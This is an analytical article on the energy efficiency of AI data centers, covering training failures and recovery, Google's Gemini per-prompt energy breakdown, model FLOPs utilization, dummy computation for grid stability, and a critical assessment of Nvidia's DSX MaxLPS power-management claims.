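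Spare machines shorten the recovery. ByteDance keeps some that have already passed their tests and loaded the necessary software, and leaves them in a low-power sleep until a failure. It calculates how many it needs to cover 99% of cases, which is only four for a job on 1,024 machines. When a job hangs for no clear reason, its engineers remove the whole group of suspect machines, often eight of which one or two are faulty, and test them after training has resumed. Many restarts are deliberate, because engineers keep changing the code during a run. ByteDance holds back the less urgent changes until the next failure to avoid a separate interruption. It can also change the code without setting up the machines again, which cut restart time on 16,384 GPUs from 768 seconds to 65.

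Once recovery is fast, GPUs can spend most of it repeating lost work. In *Leto* (2026), a 64-GPU job that already had spare machines and in-memory checkpoints took 88 seconds to recover, and the GPUs spent 53 of those seconds repeating lost steps. The paper proposes resuming on the hardware that survives a failure.

Google already trains in a similar way. When some of its TPUs fail, the system drops the block of chips they belong to and continues with the rest. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, down from the ten minutes or more Google used to spend waiting for healthy machines. The run then proceeds at about 97% of normal speed until the missing block returns. In the 186-minute example, a 30-second interruption followed by an hour at 97% speed would reduce output by 1.2%, compared with 5.4% for a ten-minute stop. Google has also sped up the search for silent data corruption, which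 could take many hours in its earlier runs. The system immediately repeats any step with suspicious results and compares the two outcomes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware fault.

Simpler changes can help as much. Reflection AI restarted its run for the last fifth of the training steps with fixes that included better alert settings, a different checkpoint frequency and more reliable detection of hardware faults. The share of time spent on lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%. If the 1.7 days of other use all came before that restart, the 92% should be compared with about 81% instead, which is still a large improvement after a few weeks' experience.

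Other work can use some of the power that a paused run leaves free. Ma and colleagues simulated a 50 MW data center that starts extra inference tasks on other GPUs just before each checkpoint and stops them as training resumes. They wanted to keep the load steady for a site with its own small power grid, but the method also gets some useful output from the pause. But training sometimes resumed before the extra tasks had finished, and the system then cut off about 4% of the requests, wasting 4.5–7.4% of the processing time.

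## Checking what the chips do with the power that reaches them

Nvidia's power budget leaves 60 MW for the AI load, but a chip can use electricity while making little progress on training a model or answering a request. It may be waiting for data or running calculations whose results nobody needs. The AI load also includes the host processors. Under a strict definition of AI work that excludes these uses, the share would be well below 60%.

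### Google's energy per prompt

Google published a breakdown of this kind for its AI assistant, Gemini, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 58% of it in active AI chips.

The researchers listed every model that helps to run the Gemini app, including those that rank answers and route prompts, and matched each model to the machines it runs on. They took readings from the machines' power supplies, separating the AI chips from the host (the processor and memory that feed them), and recorded how long each machine was idle. They multiplied the total energy by the campus's PUE to add the building's overhead, then divided by the number of prompts over a day or more to get the energy per prompt.

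They ranked the models by average energy per prompt and used the average for the model that answered the median prompt, which was 0.24 watt-hours. They preferred this to an overall mean because a small number of prompts, such as very long ones, use far more energy. The percentages therefore describe a typical text prompt, and the split for all of Gemini's electricity could differ. The study also leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and the network that carries prompts to the machines.

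The 58% looks like support for Nvidia's 60%, but the categories don't match.

| | Nvidia's budget | Google's median prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentages divide | Planned power of a 100 MW site | Energy used in May 2025 |
| Type of work | Training and inference | Inference only |
| Active AI chips | Part of the 60% | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | Part of the 60% | 25% |
| Idle reserve machines | No separate line | 10% |
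| Cooling and power delivery in the building | 20% | 8% |
| Losses inside the rack | 10% | Mostly within the chip, host and idle shares |
| Failures, restarts and checkpoints | 10% | No separate line |

Google's shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Its readings came from the power supplies, so its figure for the chip includes heat from the converters between the power supplies and the chip. Nvidia deducts that heat.

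Nvidia's AI load includes host processors, so the closest equivalent in Google's data is chips and hosts together, or 83%. Applying Nvidia's 12.5% rack loss lowers this to about 73%, and counting idle machines, which are available for AI, would raise it to 80%. Epoch AI's ratios imply that GPUs alone use about 46% of Nvidia's 100 MW, compared with 58% for Google's chips. Google's share is higher by either definition, partly because its buildings use much less power for cooling. Nvidia's 60% and Google's 58% are close only because Google's lower overhead offsets its narrower definition, which counts only the chips.

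Google was still relying on this analysis in 2026. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* repeats the comparison of May 2024 with May 2025 and warns that energy per prompt may change with models and users' habits. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* reports that the company's June 2026 environmental report gives the same 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over twelve months. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, published in August 2026 or later, still uses the 2025 percentages.

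Critics have mostly questioned Google's total. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that Google never precisely defines a prompt. According to TechRadar, the researchers Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao objected that Google had compared its median with their averages, which a few heavy prompts can raise. Neither objection casts much doubt on the split between chips, hosts and overhead.

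### Why chips wait

Even Google's 58% is the power that active chips draw, and not all of it goes into arithmetic. Dynamic power goes into computing and moving data. The rest is static power, which flows through every part of a chip that is switched on, even if that part is idle. In *Kareus*, Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) measured both while training a small language model on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Their figures work out to about 300 watts per GPU, of which 60 watts were static. A chip needs static power to work, so the 60 watts are wasted only while it waits.

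A GPU often has to wait for data from memory. To generate a token, it has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so if a weight occupies one byte, the chip does two operations for every byte it reads. Ardestani and colleagues found that a GB200 is unlikely to reach its full arithmetic speed on work with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte. Operators therefore process many requests in one batch, so that the chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. But large batches slow down each answer, so a service that has to respond quickly must limit their size.

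Chips also wait for each other's results during training, although good software exchanges these in the background while the GPUs compute. Dividing a GPU between communication and computation is hard. Wu and colleagues tried different splits on an A100, which has 108 processing blocks. When they assigned two blocks to communication in one part of a model, the exchange continued after the computation finished, leaving the other 106 blocks idle. With four blocks, the exchange finished in time. With 20, too few were left for computation, which slowed down. The best of these schedules used 24% less energy and was 12% faster than Nvidia's standard training software, which does the two jobs one after the other.

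Finally, inference chips sit idle when they have no requests to process. Google keeps machines in reserve for surges in traffic and for breakdowns elsewhere, and these machines account for the 10% in its breakdown. Machines counted as active can also be underused. In the tenth of Google's data centers that used the least energy per prompt, the AI chips used 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, compared with 0.14 across all its data centers. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the difference to busier machines. If every site matched the best ones, the chips would use 29% less energy for the same prompts, although some of the difference may come from the mix of prompts each site receives.

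### Model FLOPs utilization

Engineers have a standard measure of how much arithmetic a chip does compared with how much it could do. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the rate at which chips perform the operations a model requires, divided by their maximum rate:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

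A model needs roughly two operations per weight to process a token in inference and six in training, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights are included in the operation count.

MFU in training is usually well below half. Wu and colleagues report 99 trillion operations per second for each A100 in their baseline run. The chip's peak for this kind of work is 312 trillion, so the MFU was about 32%. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 38–43% for its much larger run on H100s. Both chips are older than the GB200, and MFU is hard to compare across generations because a chip's peak depends on the number format. An H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so the same run has half the MFU when measured against the 8-bit peak.

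Companies seldom publish MFU for inference, but the chip's specifications set an upper limit. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. When it generates text for one user, it performs two operations for each byte it reads, or at most 6.7 trillion per second, an MFU of 0.3%. A batch of 100 users could raise that to 34%. The true figures are lower, because the chip must also read stored data about each conversation. Reading a user's prompt is more efficient than writing the answer, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together.

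MFU is a share of a chip's maximum speed, and a chip's energy use isn't proportional to its speed. In the A100 run, the GPUs reached 32% of their peak arithmetic rate while drawing about 75% of their rated 400 watts. Much of that power went to moving data between memory and the processing blocks or between chips, which the model needs as much as it needs the arithmetic. Multiplying Nvidia's 60% by an MFU of 40% therefore doesn't show that only 24% of a data center's power does useful computation.

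The same experiment shows that energy use and MFU can change separately. Slowing the GPUs that would otherwise have finished early cut the energy of each training step by 7%. The step still took 5.60 seconds, so the MFU stayed the same. Another technique, overlapping communication with computation, shortened the step to 5.31 seconds, which raised the MFU to over 33% but saved less than 1% of the energy.

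### Chips that finish early

The 7% saving came from Perseus, a system by the ML.ENERGY group at the University of Michigan. *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu et al., 2023) defines "energy bloat" as energy that a training run could save without slowing down. A chip that finishes its work early and then waits for a slower one wastes energy, because running faster takes more energy for the same calculation.

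The waiting arises partly from how engineers divide a large model. They often arrange GPUs in a pipeline, where each stage handles some of the model's layers and passes its results on. The layers come in indivisible chunks, so the stages rarely take equally long. When a 3-billion-weight version of GPT-3 was split into eight stages as evenly as possible, the longest stage still took 25% more time than the shortest. For the full 175-billion-weight version, the difference was only 3%, so there may be less to save from this source in the largest models.

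Pipelines also wait for each other. A large run uses many copies of the same pipeline, and all of them must finish a step before any can start the next. If one rack overheats and its GPUs slow down by 10–50%, the other pipelines finish early and have to wait.

During the first few dozen training steps, Perseus measures how long each piece of work takes, and how much energy it uses, at every speed the GPU supports. It then calculates which pieces could run more slowly without delaying the step, and sets the GPUs' speeds accordingly. If one pipeline is running late, Perseus slows the others to match, but only down to the speed at which they use the least energy. Below that speed, the work takes so much longer that total energy use rises.

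Chung and colleagues report savings of up to 30% with little or no slowdown. They estimated that running every piece of work at its most efficient speed, regardless of delay, would save at most an average of 16% on A100s and 27% on the cheaper A40s. *Kareus*, the group's later system, also chooses when the GPUs communicate and how many processing blocks they use for it. Wu and colleagues found that it used up to 28% less energy than Perseus for the same training time. They tested it in real training only on models with up to 3 billion weights, and emulated a run with 70 billion.

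Nvidia is now working with the group to bring these methods into Megatron-LM, its free software for training large language models. The AI-generated summary of Nvidia's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* gives a target of up to roughly 25% energy savings at a similar speed, but the article itself doesn't include that figure. It describes the measurements Nvidia is making and leaves larger-scale training for later.

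By Epoch AI's ratios, saving 25% of the GPUs' power at a 100 MW training site would still free up 11 or 12 MW, more than Nvidia deducts for either racks or failures. Nvidia's budget doesn't deduct this loss. If a chip runs faster than necessary and then waits, the budget still counts its electricity as AI load.

### Dummy computation

Some operators make chips use more power while they wait, to smooth out the swings in demand that occur whenever the GPUs in a large training run pause together to exchange results. Power stations can't adjust quickly enough to match these swings. NVIDIA says generators can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

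Regular swings in power use can be worse than a single jump. Power lines and generators tend to oscillate at certain natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can make the oscillation grow, as well-timed pushes do with a playground swing. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied this for Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. In a large training job on H100s, they found that most of the power swings occurred between 0.2 and 3 times per second. Long transmission lines can oscillate less than once per second, and neighboring generators can oscillate 1 to 2.5 times per second.

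The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies of about 7 cycles per second and up, which is faster than the main power swings in that job. But *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes a quicker ripple of 5 to 30 cycles per second while the GPUs are busy, which overlaps with the shafts' natural frequencies. It notes that inference may involve fewer servers working in step, which makes the swings smaller. Dummy computation is therefore mainly used in training.

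Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU's activity. When activity drops, Firefly multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) and discards the results, then backs off when the real work resumes. It slowed training by less than 5%. Meta chose a simpler design for its 150 MW site. Ardestani and colleagues explain that detecting each pause would have required major changes to their training software, and that their power readings arrived too slowly to help. Meta's program therefore runs all the time and yields to the real work when its own instructions take longer than usual. It can make a GB200 draw almost 800 watts, and it slows the real work by less than 3%. If all 83,000 GPUs at the site paused at once, the program could maintain about 66 MW of demand.

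Nvidia's GB200 can also do this in hardware. An operator sets a minimum power, and the GPU stays above it even when it has little work. In a simulation based on the H100 job, Choukse and colleagues set the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power and found that the job used 10.5% more energy. About 9.5% of the total would go towards keeping the load steady. A lower minimum would waste less energy but allow larger swings. Even at 90%, the highest setting, the GPUs' power can vary by a fifth of their rating, because brief peaks can go 10% above that rating, so a 100 MW job could not meet a grid company's demand to keep swings within 10 MW.

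Batteries or capacitors in the racks can smooth the load without wasting energy in this way, by charging while the GPUs communicate and discharging while they compute. Choukse and colleagues recommend using them for the regular swings and leaving the start and end of a job to the GPUs' own controls. Large battery-backed supplies also help. In *Unit of Compute*, a presentation for Vertiv, Panfil (2025) compared H100 servers running from a generator and from such a supply. The generator's voltage varied by about 10%, while the supply kept its voltage change below 2 volts without using its battery. Vertiv sells these supplies, so it had a commercial interest in showing that result.

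Experience at working sites has been mixed. Malik's Bloomberg report, *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the site had batteries to reduce the strain. Others described broken cranks in small gas engines. The Uptime Institute and others said that batteries installed to absorb swings in power demand had sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks.

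Malik also reports criticism that "dummy math" wastes electricity at a time of surging demand. It does use electricity without advancing a model, but that may be worthwhile if the alternative is broken equipment. A person who works on financing data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time. If power swings caused even half of that downtime, preventing them could justify using 10% more energy. But the 80% figure is one anonymous estimate, and Malik's report doesn't separate power swings from other causes of downtime.

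Nvidia's budget doesn't mention dummy computation, and a power meter at the GPU can't distinguish it from training. An operator who counted all the power the chips draw would therefore report a higher share going to AI after turning on dummy computation. If the operator counted only the power used to make progress on a model, the share would fall.

### Tokens per joule

Counting output avoids having to decide which watts are useful. Nvidia promotes performance per watt, which for inference means tokens per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as tokens per joule. If a site measures energy at the grid connection, its tokens per joule will rise when it uses less energy for cooling, keeps its chips busy or adopts a more efficient model.

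Better models and software can improve efficiency by much more than the factor of 1.67 that an operator would gain by recovering the entire 40% that Nvidia says can be lost. Google's energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Nvidia reports that software alone improved performance per watt by up to five times in one month for DeepSeek V4, an openly available model. Such quick gains are often possible with new models because engineers have had little time to tune the software for them.

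Performance per watt depends heavily on what one chooses to test, although Nvidia calls it a metric that "can't be gamed". In the same article, the company says its GB300 systems deliver up to 25 times the performance per watt of the Hopper generation on one model, up to 20 times on another and up to 10 times on a third. Each figure is a maximum taken from a curve that shows the tradeoff between the speed of individual answers and total output. An operator who needs fast answers has to use smaller batches and gets fewer tokens per joule from the same machine.

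The amount of useful work per token also varies. A small model can produce many tokens per joule and still answer badly. If two models produce the same number of tokens per joule, but one needs 5,000 tokens to solve a problem and the other needs 1,000, the first uses five times as much energy per solution. Energy per completed task would be a better measure for a customer, but people would have to agree on which tasks to count and how good the answers must be.

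Measured energy efficiency can depend as much on the method as on the model. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, one of about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other of about 3,600. Some benchmarks run one request at a time, which leaves the chip waiting for memory, while others use realistic batches. Many count only the GPUs' electricity. For Gemini, counting only the AI chips at Google's most efficient sites gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, less than half of the 0.24 that Google found when it included everything. Tokens per joule measured at the chip would leave out every loss in Nvidia's budget. Measuring at the grid meter would include all those losses but wouldn't show which was largest.

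## Judging how much of the loss can be recovered

A site can raise its output by getting more power to its chips or by getting more work out of the power that already reaches them. Nvidia's DSX MaxLPS mostly does the second, although Nvidia offers it as a way to close the gap between 60% and the full grid input. So it could raise a site's output considerably and still leave most of the 40% loss in place.

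Nvidia launched MaxLPS, short for Maximum Land Power Shell, on 31 May 2026. The name refers to the land, grid power and building that limit a site. MaxLPS combines software that moves power between racks, settings that make each GPU more efficient, and a building design that uses 45°C liquid for cooling.

### How the software moves power

The software is called Dynamic Power Software (DPS). An operator first gives it a model of the site's electrical system, with a limit for each group of machines. Nvidia's *Concepts and Components* describes such a group as machines that share a power source, typically behind one breaker. The operator also sets a policy for how DPS may divide the power. According to Nvidia, DPS then repeats this cycle:

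1. Read the power use of the GPUs, racks and groups.
2. Find GPUs and racks that are using less than their allocation.
3. Move the unused power to others that can use it, within the operator's policy.
4. Check that the whole group is within its limit.
5. Start again with new readings.

Suppose two racks share 200 kW, and each has a fixed limit of 100 kW. One is busy and could use 115 kW, while the other needs only 80 kW. DPS can lower the second rack's limit to 85 kW and raise the first one's to 115 kW, which keeps the total at 200 kW. The busy rack then no longer has to slow down.

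Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a procedure for operators who want to test DPS, includes a sample log in which one GPU draws 843 watts. DPS sets the GPU's new limit at 985 watts, below its maximum of 1,200, which gives it some room to speed up and lets other GPUs use the rest of the power. A cycle in the log lasts six seconds, mostly spent waiting. DPS sends each new limit to a management chip in the server, and the operator's existing software still decides which jobs run where.

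Moving power between GPUs works only if some need less while others need more. Nvidia's *Power Reservation Steering (PRS)*, which covers the part of DPS that moves the power, advises switching that part off when all the GPUs run identical, steady work. A large training run comes close to that. Its GPUs speed up and slow down together, so there is little spare power to move between them, and the swings are too quick for DPS anyway.

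### Why a slower chip does more work per watt

The second part of MaxLPS relies on the physics of chips. The power a chip uses for switching its transistors is roughly:

dynamic power ∝ voltage² × clock frequency

Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, so raising a chip's frequency usually means raising its voltage too. If the two rose in proportion, dynamic power would grow with the cube of the frequency, and a chip running at 90% of its full frequency would use about 73% of its full dynamic power.

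Static power doesn't fall in the same way. Suppose a chip uses 100 watts at full speed, 20 of them static. At 90% speed it would use about 78 watts and do 15% more work per watt. Real chips usually gain less, because engineers can't lower the voltage by as large a percentage as the frequency. At very low speeds, static power makes up most of the total and work per watt falls again. But many chips running inference spend much of their time waiting for memory, and these may lose less than 10% of their output when their clocks slow by 10%.

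Nvidia has two fixed GPU settings based on this tradeoff. MaxP allows the most power, and MaxQ gives the best performance per watt. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's ready-made power profiles, which can adjust clock speeds, memory frequency and power limits. MaxLPS includes profiles for training, inference and other kinds of work.

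An operator could get much of the benefit from a fixed power limit on each rack, without moving power between racks. For example, four racks could split the power of three equally, so that each gets 75% of its full power. If their power use follows the simple model above, each runs at 88% speed, and together they do 18% more work than three racks at full power.

Nvidia's earlier claims also suggest that fixed settings matter a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for colossal gigawatt-scale Omniverse DSX data centers* (2025) reported that a feature called DSX Boost would allow about 30% more GPUs per megawatt. The AI-generated summary of Nvidia's March 2026 post gives the same figure for a 500 MW site running at MaxQ. Nvidia claims up to 40% for MaxLPS. If the March and MaxLPS figures are comparable, MaxLPS fits less than 8% more GPUs than MaxQ alone (1.40/1.30 = 1.077).

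### What Nvidia tested

Nvidia published two tests in August, both with inference.

| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Conventional reserve per rack | 125 kW | 136 kW |
| Reserve with MaxLPS | 90 kW | 101 kW |
| Extra racks on the same power | 39% | 35% |
| Performance per watt | about 1.5 times | 1.3–1.4 times |

The increase in racks comes from dividing the larger power reserve per rack by the smaller one. If the work done per rack stayed the same, as Nvidia says, performance per watt of reserved power should rise by the same ratio. It does for Vera Rubin. For GB200, the ratio is 1.39, so a 1.5-fold gain would require each rack to do about 8% more work on the smaller reserve. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference.

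The post also gives only the power reserved for the racks, not the power they drew. If a GB200 rack never drew more than 90 kW while running Kimi-K2.5, Nvidia could have cut the reserve without saving any electricity.

The Vera Rubin figures are harder to interpret because Nvidia's documentation puts the rack's maximum at 227 kW instead of 136. In an example from a 20 November copy of that documentation, Nvidia fits 400 GPUs into each megawatt of site power at a PUE of 1.1. That leaves 909 kW for 5.6 racks, or 164 kW per rack, including each rack's share of the network. Budgeting 164 kW per rack instead of 227 allows 39% more racks, which is close to the percentage in the August test, although the kilowatt figures differ widely.

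Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports that Nvidia promised 40,000 Rubin GPUs on 100 MW, which is the same 400 per megawatt. If each rack needed only 101 kW, the site could hold about 65,000 GPUs. Network equipment outside the racks accounts for only part of that gap. The lower figures may leave out some of the rack's power, or they may apply only to the model Nvidia tested. Nvidia hasn't explained the gap. An operator who planned for 101 kW per rack and needed 164 would have bought far too many racks.

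Nvidia calls the 40% for Vera Rubin a projection, and its November documentation described testing of that system as still in progress.

### Two different figures of 40%

Nvidia's 40% loss and its 40% gain measure different things, so one doesn't cancel the other. The loss is a share of grid input, and recovering all of it would give AI 67% more power. The gain is in the number of GPUs. An operator can fit 40% more GPUs into the same power supply by giving each one 29% less power.

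That is probably also the source of Nvidia's claim, in its October release, that MaxLPS can produce the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power, which is nearly the same claim expressed as a power saving. Nvidia also gives 40% as the share of an AI data center's operating expenses that can go to power, but that number is unrelated to either figure.

The three deductions in Nvidia's power budget show how much of the loss MaxLPS can recover:

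| Deduction | Nvidia's budget | With MaxLPS at a PUE of 1.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power delivery | 20 MW | 9 MW | Warmer cooling liquid |
| Rack losses | 10 MW | 11 MW | Same percentage of a larger IT load |
| Failures and restarts | 10 MW | 11 MW | Same percentage of a larger IT load |
| Left for AI | 60 MW | 68 MW | |

At a 100 MW site, cutting the PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 gives the computers 90.9 MW instead of 80 MW, or 13.6% more power. This gain comes almost entirely from the design of the building and the racks, though DPS can help a little by passing spare cooling power to the GPUs.

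DPS targets stranded power, which is separate from the three deductions. It doesn't stop voltage converters from giving off heat, and it doesn't prevent crashes or speed up recovery, for which Nvidia offers other software. A site that adopted all of MaxLPS would therefore still lose 32% of its grid input by Nvidia's accounting, and would have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

It is unclear whether the 40% gain already includes better cooling. Nvidia says an operator needs a site designed for 45°C cooling to get the full 40%. But its 400-GPU example appears to use a PUE of 1.1 both with and without MaxLPS, and the August tests compared only the racks. If the cooling gain is additional to the 40%, a new site could hold 58% more GPUs than one with a PUE of 1.25 that reserved the full 227 kW per rack. If the 40% already includes the cooling gain, the racks contribute a gain of only 23%.

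Vertiv's October claim of 30% more output is different again, because the gain comes from opening a data center sooner, which doesn't reduce the 40% loss. A site that has run for 26 months will have produced 30% more than one that has run for 20, even if both get the same output from each megawatt. Nvidia's designs can save construction time too. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA erweitert DSX-Plattform für KI-Rechenzentren* reports that systems built into containers at a factory should be ready 14 days after they reach a prepared site, instead of up to six months.

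### What a site needs

Nvidia's full gain assumes that the site runs inference. Training takes more power per rack, so a site that starts with training can run fewer racks. A 100 MW site planned for 40,000 GPUs needs space for about 556 racks. If its first customers needed the full 227 kW per rack, it could run about 400 at most. Nvidia expects operators to fill the remaining rack positions later, as more of the work shifts to inference.

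Until then, the operator has paid for space and equipment that it can't fully use. Nvidia advises building the network, power and cooling for the final number of GPUs from the start. The wiring and cooling at each rack also have to handle MaxP, because DPS may send any one rack more power than the average. Nvidia says existing sites can also use MaxLPS if they have stranded power to recover and enough cooling, network capacity and space for more racks.

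The software wasn't ready for general use when Evans spoke. It was in developer preview in August, and a copy of the documentation from 22 October still described it that way. In that documentation, Nvidia warned that the software might change significantly and that operators shouldn't use it in production except as part of an authorized collaboration.

### When many racks peak together

Fitting more racks behind the same breaker can overload it, a risk that static provisioning avoids. In the pilot procedure, Nvidia puts four GB200 racks on 375 kW, the power it would normally reserve for three. If all four drew 125 kW, they would exceed the limit by a third, which is more than twice the overload that can trip one of Meta's main switchboards within a minute.

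DPS's main safeguard is limiting the GPUs' power. If every rack is busy at once, there is no unused power to move, so DPS must hold them all below full speed. Users then wait longer for answers, but the breaker shouldn't trip. For an inference service, this is most likely when demand is highest, which is when the operator most wants the extra output.

DPS's reaction speed also matters. If a breaker trips after a minute of overload, a six-second cycle leaves time to correct the overload first. Nvidia's page on steering gives a default of 90 seconds, which could be too slow on its own. No version is fast enough for spikes lasting milliseconds, which Nvidia leaves to the hardware and the electrical protection. The GB300's power supplies store some energy to handle these spikes, and Nvidia says they can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%.

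DPS also depends on accurate information. It can't control a rack's network switches, so the operator enters a fixed allowance for their power use, 11.2 kW for a standard GB200 rack. If the real figure is higher, the group could exceed its limit without DPS detecting it. Before the pilot, Nvidia has operators check that every server reports its power use and accepts new limits, ideally within about a second. Even so, Nvidia promises only a "best-effort" response to power emergencies, and the building's own breakers and controls still have to protect the equipment.

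### Results from operators

Lambda, which rents out GPUs, is one of two cloud companies that have tried MaxLPS on their own equipment. According to IT之家's *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (2026), Lambda ran 19 B200 servers on the power that 16 would need at full power. Output rose from about 4 million to 5 million tokens per second, which the article reports as a 24% increase, and performance per watt rose by 23%.

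The British company Nscale tested four GB300 racks in Iceland. Nvidia reports 49% more output and 37% more GPU capacity on a power budget of 264 kW. That is 66 kW per rack, less than half the 135 kW allotted per rack in Nvidia's pilot procedure, so the budget may cover only the GPUs.

In both tests, output rose by a larger percentage than the number of GPUs. Each GPU produced about 4% more at Lambda and 9% more at Nscale, with a smaller power allowance. Running the chips more slowly can't explain this increase. Better software settings might explain it, or the runs may have differed in some other way. Nvidia's release doesn't give response times for either test, so users may also have had to wait longer. Hardwareluxx cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable because the companies used different test environments.

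Neither result is independent, since Nvidia announced both and the two companies are its customers. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt. Who Actually Captures It?* (2026) lists independent confirmation of the 40% as something still to watch for.

Nvidia's pilot procedure would be a more careful test. Operators run the same work for at least an hour on three ordinary racks and then on four managed ones, and compare output, errors and response times over a steady period of at least 30 minutes. But as Nvidia acknowledges, this comparison can't separate the benefit of moving power from the benefit of giving each rack less. A third run, with four racks at a fixed 75% limit, would show how much DPS adds.

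The gain also depends on how a data center already allocates power. Without MaxLPS, Meta reserved 32% less power than each rack's maximum and so fitted 47% more racks than static provisioning would have allowed. A company that has already taken such steps should expect a much smaller gain than Nvidia advertises.

Adoption of MaxLPS is at an early stage. In the summary of its October release, Nvidia describes eight companies, including CoreWeave and Google Cloud, as "planning to use" it, but further down it describes the same companies as only "exploring" it. IT-Online's *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (2026) also uses "exploring" for the software.

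Lancium, which develops land with grid connections for data centers, plans to use MaxLPS across its campuses. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* points out that Lancium's 15 GW is a development pipeline rather than installed equipment, and only 4 GW is under lease. Nvidia is investing in Lancium and in Cloverleaf, another developer that has adopted Nvidia's designs, so their support is weak evidence that MaxLPS works.

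### Who gains from the extra GPUs

Nvidia gains most directly, because MaxLPS lets it sell up to 40% more GPUs to a site whose grid connection can't grow. Nvidia cares a great deal about the supply of such sites. The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck* quotes Huang saying that Nvidia tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world".

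Since July 2026, Nvidia has also offered some cloud companies credit support in return for a percentage of the revenue from the equipment they buy, on top of its usual price. Futurum Group notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed the percentage, so outsiders can't tell how much of any extra revenue those companies would keep.

The operator's gain is less certain. IT之家 reports that Nvidia promises up to 40% more GPUs but only up to 35% more tokens from the same site power. If both maximums apply to the same site, the operator has to buy 40% more GPUs, and each produces about 4% fewer tokens. That can still pay off if the operator would otherwise wait years for a larger grid connection. An operator that can easily get more power might do better to run fewer GPUs at a higher power setting.

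Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, criticizes Nvidia for measuring the benefit as revenue per gigawatt, which leaves out the cost of the equipment. Lockwood also says Huang's calculation assumes that every GPU is busy all year, and cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70–80% in two years. Extra GPUs that sit idle for months while an operator finds customers could lose much of their value before they earn anything.

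Large cloud companies can also write their own power-management software. Futurum Group sees this as a threat to Nvidia's plan, because the companies with the most GPUs also have the most to save.

### Whether total electricity use would fall

An operator can use MaxLPS to produce the same output with less power, or more output with the same power. Only the first reduces electricity use, and operators have little reason to choose it. Lockwood estimates that electricity for a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $850 million a year. Huang, as quoted by Futurum Group, puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt site at $50–60 billion. Saving 30% of the electricity would be worth about $255 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of leaving part of such a site unused.

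Using stranded power raises consumption. In Nvidia's 540 kW example, a fifth rack would raise the total draw by 25%, from 370 kW to about 462 kW. The site would produce more tokens, but each would take as much electricity as before unless the GPUs also ran at a more efficient setting.

If the 23% gain in performance per watt in Lambda's test refers to the power the servers drew, each token took about 19% less electricity. But the cluster's total electricity use stayed about the same, because it produced 24% more tokens.

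Total use across the industry could still fall if those extra tokens replaced output from less efficient data centers. Those sites would have to reduce their load, which is unlikely while customers are waiting for capacity. Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, yet its electricity use rose 37%, according to Clubic's headline about the company's 2026 environmental report. Large savings per prompt can therefore coincide with rising consumption, although these figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth, because Google does much more than answer prompts.
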